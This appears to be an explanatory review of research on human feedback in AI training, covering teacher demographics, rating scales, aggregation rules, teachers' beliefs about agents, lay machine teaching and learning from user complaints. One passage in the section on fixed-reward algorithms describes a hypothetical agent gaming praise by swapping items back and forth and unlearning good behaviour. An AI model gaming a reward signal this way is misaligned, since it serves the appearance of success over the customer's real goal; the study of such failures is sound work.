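The PRISM dataset can be used to study differences among teachers because its participants chose what to discuss and each rating is linked to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Kirk and colleagues sorted the participants' opening prompts into 22 topics. They found some significant links between people's backgrounds and the topics they chose, but people of many backgrounds contributed to every topic. In a survey beforehand, participants broadly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the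 importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed far more about whether it should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and responses spread across the scale.

PRISM also shows that a group can be diverse in some ways but not others. Kirk and colleagues matched their American and British samples to census data and ran 33 further national studies to balance the world's regions. But all the participants spoke English, most were at least somewhat familiar with language models, and the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

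Some judgments hardly vary between groups. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*) had 550 raters, mostly American and British, choose the better of two actions in about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Raters chose the more empathetic action 42% of the time, whether they came from England, the United States or elsewhere. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The youngest raters chose it slightly more often, at 47%, compared with 41–42% for the older age groups.

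These are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, though, so two groups could each choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. The result is good evidence against large overall differences in how much these groups value empathy, but it doesn't show that they would give the frightened manager the same advice.

### Differences in the trained model

A real difference in ratings between teacher groups may have no effect on the model, because training on comparisons isn't affected by how strict or generous a group is overall. The odds ratios in the table above mostly measure differences in overall strictness, so they can't be used to predict how training will change the model.

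Ali and colleagues therefore trained models on each group's ratings separately. They used DPO on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then scored the trained models' outputs. It gave toxicity a score between 0 and 1 and marked each output as emotionally aware or not. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were:

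| Ratings used for training | Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

The first two figures mean that about five more outputs in 100 counted as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that measure by 0.083, so the effect of the choice of group was more than half as large. For toxicity, the full effect of training was −0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings.

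Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. Ali and colleagues conclude that models learn a group's values without unintended changes in other qualities. But the experiment measured only two qualities and can't rule out small changes.

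One reason to treat the group differences with caution is that GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal or White raters. A higher score means that it rated more outputs as emotionally aware. Two human experts checked 50 outputs and agreed with it 85% of the time, but this is weak evidence of whose standard it applies. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than other participants did, but they did not judge the trained models.

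All seven models learned from the same ratings. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model, but other people from the same groups might not have produced it. Only 138 participants were Black, and each rated five answers, so the Black raters' dataset contained at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Most of the matching ratings from White participants must have been about other answers. Two random groups of this size would also produce somewhat different models, and Ali and colleagues don't report how different.

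Finally, raters within each group often disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. A model trained on one group's feedback may therefore depend a good deal on which individuals took part. The three differences are plausible, and the make-up of the group probably does affect the trained model, but the exact size of the differences is uncertain.

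Lerner and colleagues provide a useful check on whether models learn something specific to a group. They trained classifiers, which do a job similar to a reward model's, on the labels of one group at a time. If each group had a distinct view that the classifier could learn, each classifier should predict its own group best. Mostly this did not happen:

| Labels to predict | Accuracy after training on the same group | Accuracy after training on the other group |
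|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |
| White raters' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Other raters' | 55.6% | 58.4% |

Random guessing would score 50% on this measure. The classifiers trained on different groups performed significantly differently, but so would classifiers trained on different amounts of data or on labels that differed in consistency. The test is also indirect. The older data contained few personal opinions, so the classifiers had to learn the raters' guesses about the average American, and people with different values may make similar guesses.

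The researchers then combined the group-trained classifiers by vote, giving each group equal weight. The vote predicted labels significantly better than a single classifier for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. Equal weight may have helped small groups that had little influence on the single classifier. But several classifiers voting together usually outperform one, and predictions also improved for some of the largest of the 24 combinations. A vote among classifiers trained on random subsets of the raters would have been a fairer comparison.

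### Rating scales and rules for combining ratings

In the same project, Ali and colleagues varied how they prepared the toxicity ratings, which in some cases made a bigger difference than who had supplied them. The results show the change in toxicity relative to the model before training:

| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
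| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Rule for combining raters | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| | Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rater's score | −0.146 |
| | Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The researchers didn't have people rate answers on the shorter scales, but made those scales by merging categories of the five-point ratings. For the two-point version, they also left out the neutral ratings. These changes remove both data and distinctions, since an answer that is somewhat toxic and one that is extremely toxic end up in the same category and can't form a training pair. The 22% advantage of five points over two therefore shows the effect of discarding detail after collecting it, but doesn't show that people would give worse feedback on a two-point scale.

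The combination rules also produce different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, while the average and the majority vote give one for each of the 1,761 answers. Raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of answers, so the unanimous version has only roughly 260 ratings, less than a twentieth of the full number. One would expect its poor result from so little data, whether or not disagreement between raters is useful.

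Comparing the average with the majority vote is fairer, because both use one rating per answer. Ali and colleagues argue that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging hides who disagreed just as much, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

A simpler explanation is that majority voting works badly with about three raters and five options. If the raters choose 1, 3 and 4, no score has a majority, so the rule picks one at random. The average, 2.7, rounds to 3 and uses all three opinions. This would also explain why majority voting hardly beat taking one rater's score. The experiment supports using all the information raters give, but it is weaker evidence that minority views in particular made the models less toxic. Measuring toxicity this way also assumes that everyone wants less of what GPT-4o-mini considers toxic.

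### Acceptable answers that lose

All of these rules still assume that one answer is better than another, but a rater may be happy with both. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often choosing a single best answer excludes others that people would accept. Twenty Malaysians from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous communities judged answers to 107 prompts about issues in Malaysia. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not.

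On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the approval of at least two people. A rule that kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard the others. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

Picking a single winner also exaggerated the differences between answers. The answer in first position won on 57 prompts and the answer in third position on only 14, but a majority accepted the first-position answer on 79 prompts and the third-position answer on 73. Part of the exaggeration comes from the 44 prompts where two or more answers tied for the win, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie.

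Chua and colleagues interpret the 79% as a sign that different cultural, historical and regional outlooks coexist. The figure itself can't show this. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. Suppose every acceptance were an independent event with that probability. An answer would then win at least two votes out of three with probability

$$3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 + 0.65^3 \approx 0.72$$

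and about 81% of prompts would have at least two such answers, slightly more than in the study. With a requirement of unanimous approval, the calculation gives 18% and the study found 21.5%. These rates are what one would get from people who simply find most answers good enough.

The written reasons are better evidence of different outlooks. On the use of Malay in a private company, for example, participants accepted both a practical answer about business and one about language and national identity. A few examples from 20 people can't show how common such cases are.

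Chua and colleagues did not train a model, and whether training loses the less popular answers depends on the method. Fine-tuning on only the winning answers loses the others. A reward model keeps them, because it gives similar scores to answers that are similarly popular. Training the policy against that reward model can then remove much of the variety. If 60% of labels favour one of two answers and β is 0.1, an optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by about 58. A model that initially gave both equally often would then give the favoured answer 98% of the time.

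Taubenfeld and colleagues found models about as one-sided as this. On dilemmas that divided people evenly, the 25 models they tested recommended the same action in more than 91% of repeated attempts, on average. Models from ten different families also agreed with each other at least 83% of the time. The researchers told the models to commit to one action and did not study how developers had trained the models, so preference training may be only part of the cause. Still, recruiting a more varied group of teachers probably won't produce more varied advice if the training method turns a narrow majority into a near-certainty. For the shopping agent, this matters most when several actions are acceptable but customers would want different ones, because the agent could ask the customer instead of choosing.

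### What a group label can predict

Demographic labels are poor predictors of how a particular person will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict 147,297 individual judgments of whether texts were, for example, offensive, polite or safe. The judgments came from 2,614 raters in the United States. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number for the rater.

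Demographics improved the model's predictions somewhat when it had already seen other ratings by the same people. Their ID numbers improved the predictions much more, and adding demographics to the IDs did not improve them further. Demographics barely helped for people the model had not seen before.

Demographics helped because the model used them to recognize individuals. The gains were largest for raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data and so identified them. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. Orlikowski and colleagues mention that earlier studies conflict on this, and that demographics predicted individual ratings better than IDs did in work by Fleisig and colleagues (2023).

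This is consistent with the group differences that Ali and colleagues found. Suppose that 50% of women and 45% of men call an answer toxic, in a group with equal numbers of each. Someone who always predicts "not toxic" is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing each rater's gender doesn't improve on this, because "not toxic" is still the best guess for men and both guesses are equally good for women. But a developer who hires only men will collect labels that lean in the same direction across many answers. Raters' backgrounds are also a poor guide to their reliability, since they explained almost none of the differences in consistency in PluriHarms.

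Developers also can't safely fill a gap in the group by asking a language model to stand in for the missing people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave AI judges profiles such as "Black woman" and compared their ratings with those of real people. On politeness, the profiles generally brought the judges' ratings closer to human ratings, but mainly because the judges had started too low and the profiles raised all their ratings. Only 5 of 11 profiles shifted the ratings in the same direction that the real group differed from the average, which is no better than chance.

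A varied group of teachers is most useful when the judgment draws on experiences that only some people have. In Ali and colleagues' study, which used prompts about gender, the raters' gender affected their ratings of toxicity and stereotypes but not their ratings of helpfulness. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that background matters most when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ+ people judge homophobic comments. They also cite Jiang and colleagues' (2024) study of sexist language, in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics.

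None of these studies involved an agent that acts in steps, so choosing teachers for one is partly guesswork. On whether a shopping agent should ask before it pays, a teacher's age or gender may be less informative than whether an unexpected 95-euro charge would overdraw their account. Developers can ask teachers about this directly. For some questions, such as whether the agent ordered size 42, a more varied group adds nothing, because any teacher can see the answer in the order.

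## What teachers understand about the model they are teaching

Two teachers can agree that an agent's order for size 42 boots is correct and still give different feedback, because each compares it with what they are used to seeing. A teacher who has watched the agent order sandals all week may click thumbs up, while one used to an agent that also finds a discount may click thumbs down.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced this effect with a virtual dog. Crowd workers had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and programmed its first two walks to match. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs made a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest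 permitted route. On the third walk, every dog made the detour. After each step, workers moved a slider between −50 for punishment and 50 for praise and treats. These are their ratings of the first step of the third walk, which was the same for all dogs:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

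Most workers who had seen a bad dog praised a step that most of the others punished. The "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly.

### Why algorithms with a fixed reward go wrong

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected value if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected value if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the wrong boots are worth 0 points, the right boots delivered late 6, and the right boots on time 10. Getting the right boots late has an advantage of about 6 if the agent nearly always buys the wrong ones, but about −4 if it nearly always gets the right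 boots on time. The advantage of getting the right boots on time shrinks from about 10 to almost 0 as the agent does so more regularly.

TAMER, Knox and Stone's approval-predicting algorithm, cannot represent this change. Once on-time orders are routine, the teacher gives them neutral ratings, so their predicted approval falls towards 0. The agent hasn't tried a late order since one earned 6 points, so the predicted approval for late orders stays high, and the agent goes back to ordering late. MacGlashan and colleagues give a robot example in which TAMER can unlearn good behaviour this way.

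If an agent tries to collect as much praise as possible, and the teacher praises it each time it replaces the wrong boots in the basket with the right ones, it can get more praise by swapping the boots back and forth than by finishing the order. Earlier researchers had seen similar loops.

The alternative that MacGlashan and colleagues propose is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses each piece of feedback $f$ directly to change the policy's parameters $\theta$:

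$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here α sets the step size. Praise makes the action more probable, punishment makes it less probable, and neutral feedback leaves the policy unchanged, so a teacher can stop praising a good habit without erasing it. If the feedback equals the advantage, the method converges to a policy that no small change would improve. The researchers used the method to teach a physical robot five behaviours.

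The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When an alright dog makes its usual detour, the advantage is zero, yet workers punished the detour heavily. They may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of feedback, as it was programmed to do.

Comparisons avoid part of this problem in language-model training, because the agent's usual standard $V$ cancels out, as a rater's strictness does, leaving only the difference in $Q$. $V$ doesn't cancel out of ratings or thumbs up/down votes. If users' expectations rise as models improve, an answer that once earned a thumbs up may later earn a thumbs down, and pooling both votes in one dataset will make the change look like disagreement about the answer.

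### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even in a comparison, $Q$ depends on what the agent will do next, which the teacher has to guess. Suppose a teacher compares two unfinished runs. In one, the agent has opened an online marketplace with bargains and many fake listings. In the other, it has opened a familiar shop. The marketplace run is worth 10 points if the agent then picks a genuine listing and −10 if it picks a fake, while the shop run is worth 0. A teacher who thinks the agent recognizes fakes 90% of the time values the marketplace run at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and prefers it. If the agent actually recognizes them 30% of the time, the run is worth −4, and training on the teacher's label steers the agent towards a marketplace where it usually picks a fake.

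*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds the teacher's beliefs about the agent's abilities into the preference formula. The teacher scores each action by its advantage for the agent that the teacher imagines. The best belief is the one that leads to the best policy after training. If error-free labels are unlimited and the agent is capable of perfect behaviour, the teacher should assume that the agent will act perfectly. Real agents often fall short, and then a teacher who assumes perfection can do harm. For a simple setting, the paper proves that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers the trained agent's performance by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 times the error, so the guarantee is loose.

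They also simulated the problem on a small grid with cliffs. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and a simulated teacher judged its paths while expecting the same share or a different one. These are the trained agents' average scores:

| Random moves the teacher expected | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
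| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best score in three of the four columns. In Dandekar and colleagues' figures, underrating an agent lowered its score more than overrating it did, although they stress the danger of overrating, which leads the agent to walk too close to the cliff. Teachers who expected a flawless agent to slip lowered its score by 4.4 to 6.2 points, while teachers who expected a clumsy agent to be flawless lowered its score by 0.4 points at 30% random moves and 1.1 at 50%. If this carries over to language-model agents, raters whose impression of them is a few years out of date could make a good agent perform worse.

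To test whether beliefs affect real people's labels, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The final analysis covered 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards caution than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who saw the crashes would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving about 65% of the time.

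Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers excluded 113 of the 259 people they recruited and used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Participants who had seen the crash video also wrote more critically about the car's skills, according to ratings by GPT-4. This is evidence against the possibility that the video made people more nervous about driving in general without changing their opinion of this car.

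Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing teachers examples of the current agent's behaviour before they judge it, and updating the examples as training proceeds. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could use the same method to push labels in a preferred direction by showing only successes.

### Training people to answer as the algorithm assumes

A teacher with accurate beliefs may still judge behaviour by a different standard from the one the algorithm assumes. For example, suppose a vehicle in a game loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, scoring 0. In another, it makes three moves straight towards the goal, scoring −3. Most reward-learning algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with the higher score, which is the first. A teacher who judges the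 quality of the decisions will prefer the second, and the algorithm will then wrongly infer that something in those three moves was rewarding in itself.

Researchers usually respond by looking for a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make people fit the formula, without changing what they value. They tested three interventions:

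| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Show people the quantity they are supposed to compare | Answers closely matched the intended formula |
| Train people to judge by that quantity | Answers closely matched it, but in a follow-up with a new task, one of the formulas no longer fitted |
| Change only the wording of the question | Answers moved in the intended direction, but significantly only for some formulas and settings |

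The first intervention is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the quantity would already know the reward and wouldn't need teachers. The second is practical, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people got tired when they had to apply the rule they had been taught to an unfamiliar task. That is a concern for general-purpose agents, whose raters may judge a shopping task and then a spreadsheet task. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, so developers could try it first.

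These experiments used multi-step tasks, not language models. The competing formulas mostly coincide when a model gives a single answer to a single prompt, but they differ when teachers judge pieces of a longer run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore expect their approach to be most useful for language models that work over many steps.

Instructions can also change feedback unintentionally. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to instil a norm. For example, a rater might mark an agent down for paying without asking, even if they wouldn't mind it themselves, because they think a machine should ask. Telling raters what their labels are for is therefore part of the instructions.

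### What lay teachers get wrong about the learner

People's assumptions about the learner are easier to see when they choose the training examples themselves. For *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) had 100 crowd workers teach an image classifier to tell three household objects apart, such as three jars of spice. Each worker took 30 photos of each object with a phone. The researchers asked for a model that would recognize the objects "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", which requires varied photos.

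Most people understood this, and 77 of the 100 varied at least one of distance, angle, background or lighting. One of the other 23 explained that the pictures should look similar, which would make sense for a person memorizing a jar but gives a classifier little to generalize from. Several participants assumed the model would read the labels. Four also photographed the contents of the packages, as if the model would connect cinnamon powder with its jar.

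Participants then tested their models, and 30 of them used photos with no variation. A model trained on front views of a jar on one table will do well when its teacher tests it with more front views on the same table. The 22 people who said they would change nothing had an average score of 0.98 out of 1 on their own tests, so they had no reason to suspect a weakness. Everyone then retrained from scratch, with a bonus offered for improvement, and the average score rose from 0.746 to 0.749. One round of practice with the interface evidently taught people little, although the participants' own tests might have missed some improvement.

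More informative feedback to the teacher may help. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it sets of three tokens. The robot followed a simple fixed rule: it learned whatever the three tokens had in common, or that they all differed in some respect. Before each turn, people wrote down what they meant to teach. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, matched this intention with what the robot had actually learned, and one group received a score based on the mismatch. A second group learned only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third got no such feedback. There were 50 people in each group:

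| Feedback to the teacher | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between intention and learning | 80.9% |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73.4% |
| None | 68.3% |

The advantage over no feedback is fairly well supported. The advantage over simple feedback was barely significant on a one-sided test and would not be significant on the usual two-sided test. Richter and colleagues' formula is also inconsistent with one of their worked examples on whether an intended lesson that the robot missed counts as a mismatch, so it isn't entirely clear what information people got from the score.

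The teachers did not feel that they understood the robot any better. The mismatch group averaged 2.06 out of 5 when asked whether they had a correct idea of how it learned, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues still infer from the faster teaching that the teachers understood the robot better. A simpler explanation is that the score stopped people from repeating what didn't work, even if they didn't know why it failed.

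*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) found a similar gap between teaching well and knowing what one has taught. Thirty-four people, 29 of whom had minimal or no experience of developing AI, taught a program to drive in a racing game. Half taught by demonstration alone, and the other half could also type instructions such as "Stay within the grey track". A language model turned these instructions into the structure of a small driving program, and the demonstrations then determined its numerical parameters. The program also described its strategy to the teacher in plain English.

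On the training track, the two groups' programs drove about equally fast, at average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. The group with instructions needed 44% less demonstration data, and its programs were faster by 8 to 11 points on new tracks, from awkward starting positions and when the researchers disturbed the controls. People's instructions seem to have contributed to this, since programs that the language model designed without them did worse in an ablation. Yet when participants predicted how their program would do on new tracks, the group with instructions did not expect significantly better results than the other group.

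The program could also learn the wrong meaning of an instruction. If a teacher wrote "go fast" but drove slowly, it learned the slow speed as the meaning of "fast". Many people can explain a task better than they can perform it, so an agent that learns from both words and examples needs a way to tell which to follow.

### Familiarity, practice and knowledge of the task

None of these experiments directly tests whether people familiar with machine learning train better models. The closest evidence comes from Knox and Stone's car task, in which the few trainers from outside computer science did no worse than the rest. Zhu and colleagues had too few experienced participants for a useful comparison.

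Hong and colleagues recorded how familiar people were with machine learning but did not relate this to the models' scores. Six people had never heard of machine learning, 45 had heard of it without knowing what it does, 48 had a broad understanding and one had extensive knowledge. In the published counts, 15 of the 51 people in the first two categories (29%) took photos with no variation, compared with 8 of the other 49 (16%). The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce it in a sample of this size.

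*Towards Teachable Conversational Agents* (Chhibber and Law, 2021) reports that teachers' backgrounds had no significant effect on how well they taught a chatbot. Sixty crowd workers taught it to sort news articles into four categories by telling it which words mattered. The chatbot used word counts and a simple statistical classifier, not a language model. Its accuracy was around 70% for some of the most successful teachers and 10% for the least successful. The background questions covered such things as experience with chatbots, experience of teaching and knowledge of the news topics, so the result is only weak evidence about whether knowing machine learning helps. With 60 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

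Teachers' behavior during the session predicted the result better. Scores were higher when teachers exchanged more messages with the chatbot and tested it more often. Every 20 additional tests were associated with an increase of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing may have shown teachers what to correct, or conscientious teachers may have both tested more and taught better.

Skill with the controls is separate from both kinds of knowledge. Zhu and colleagues had everyone practise with the gamepad first, until they had driven three good laps in a row or made 20 attempts. Without this practice, poor gamepad skills could have been mistaken for poor teaching. Knowledge of the task hardly varied in these studies, because nearly anyone can recognize a spice jar or a sports article. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how lay people teach ordinary tasks, but not to the teaching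 of tasks that need a specialist.

Chhibber and Law also found that more teachers were not always better. A classifier already trained on 120,000 labelled articles scored 0.890. Adding the best teacher's words raised this to 0.901, and adding the worst teacher's lowered it to 0.872. Adding every teacher's words gave 0.884, slightly worse than adding none. That loss is tiny, though, and the classifier had little left to learn.

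People's corrections can help a robot with new tasks if a system sorts them first. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collected spoken-style corrections such as "no, go higher" from 20 people who watched a simulated robot arm, seven of whom had no robotics experience. A language model grouped related corrections, removed those that conflicted with each other or with code that had worked, and condensed the rest into general advice. Another language model consulted this advice when it wrote code for the robot, without any retraining. On five new tasks in simulation, the robot succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 42% for the next-best method. Sorting made less difference on a real robot, where people could also correct it during the test. That robot succeeded 88% of the time with sorting and 84% without.

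### What stops users from giving useful feedback

Chatbot users face an additional problem, because nobody has assigned them the job of teaching. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, among them school teachers and retired people, used them mainly for simpler things such as factual questions. The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback:

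| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts a new chat or does the work alone |
| Verifiability | Makes claims that are hard to check | Skims the answer and accepts it |
| Communication | Doesn't ask what the user means | Can't put the fault into words |
| Informativeness | Does too little or too much | Writes something like "try again" |

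Several inexperienced users didn't know that they could give feedback at all. A developer could fix this unfamiliarity with the product without explaining any machine learning. But experienced users also gave vague feedback, often because repeating the request was less work than explaining the fault.

Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model asked what they meant. Twenty people completed one writing task with this interface and one with ChatGPT. The researchers classified every message that commented on the chatbot's work:

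| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Were clearly expressed | 78% | 85% (not significant) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

The software added highlighted passages to users' messages, which may explain some of the extra length. The first two improvements are more convincing, and they fit the idea that people often know what is wrong but find it tedious to describe where the problem is. A shopping agent could let the customer click on "water-resistant" in a listing and write "not good enough".

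Participants felt that they were expressing themselves better, but clarity did not improve significantly. They were no more satisfied with the finished texts, and nine of the 20 said the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. All were volunteers who already knew chatbots, so ordinary customers may be less willing to make the effort. Sharma and colleagues suggest using such comments to train models, but they did not train one, so they did not test whether the added detail would improve a model's behaviour.

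## Whether users' everyday reactions carry a usable signal

Few users see an interface designed to help them give good feedback, but they react to a model's answers anyway. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages retried an earlier request and gave some indication of what was wrong with the answer. After the fifth turn of a conversation, the share was 83%. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed praise or thanks. Developers therefore get many complaints without asking for them, but researchers disagree about whether training on them improves a model.

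### From a reply to a training example

Suppose a customer asks the shopping agent for waterproof boots, and the agent recommends an 80-euro pair that it calls waterproof. The customer replies, "The listing says water-resistant. And I'd prefer brown."

To use a user's reply, software first has to recognize it as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. The researchers agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.70), so the task is feasible, and newer models probably do it better.

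The next step is to classify the feedback. A user may repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error with or without correcting it, ask for clarification, or praise the answer. The boots customer points out an error and corrects it. But users' corrections can be wrong. One WildChat user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word".

Software must then decide whether the feedback applies to everyone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model judge whether acting on each complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a person who reviewed 165 of its decisions considered 86% correct. The complaint about waterproofing would pass this test because the agent's claim was false for every customer. The preference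 for brown would fail, but it could go into this customer's profile. Treating personal wishes as general rules is risky because users want different things. Jin and colleagues found that among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred detailed answers and 36% preferred concise ones.

Finally, a model uses the complaint to rewrite the original answer, perhaps recommending the 95-euro waterproof pair. The developer stores the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, and can then use both for DPO training like any other preference data.

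Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. Their model calculates the probability of each token of its original answer twice, once from the conversation up to that point and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. The reward for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

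where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's reply and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to that token. If the probability of "waterproof" was 0.6 without the reply and is 0.05 with it, the reward is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, and training makes the word less likely. The words that state the price hardly change in probability, so they get a reward near zero. An irrelevant reply should have little effect for the same reason. But the method depends on the model not believing users too readily. If a customer wrongly insists that a waterproof pair leaks and the model accepts this, training will penalize a true statement.

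### The dispute over complaints

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They collected 20,000 conversations for each version of the experiment and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it saw only the request. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-turn questions, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. A GPT-4 judge scored both:

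| Source of conversations and model | MT-Bench, complaint hidden / shown | WildBench, complaint hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on MT-Bench in three of four cases and hurt on WildBench in all four. The pattern was the same in a comparison with new answers to randomly chosen requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. Complaints about personal preferences may have added to the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model trained on the revised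 answer learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that complaints are useful but that the usual evaluation hides the benefit. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after filtering out the personal ones, and had a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) revise the original answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had resolved the issue. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint:

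| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |
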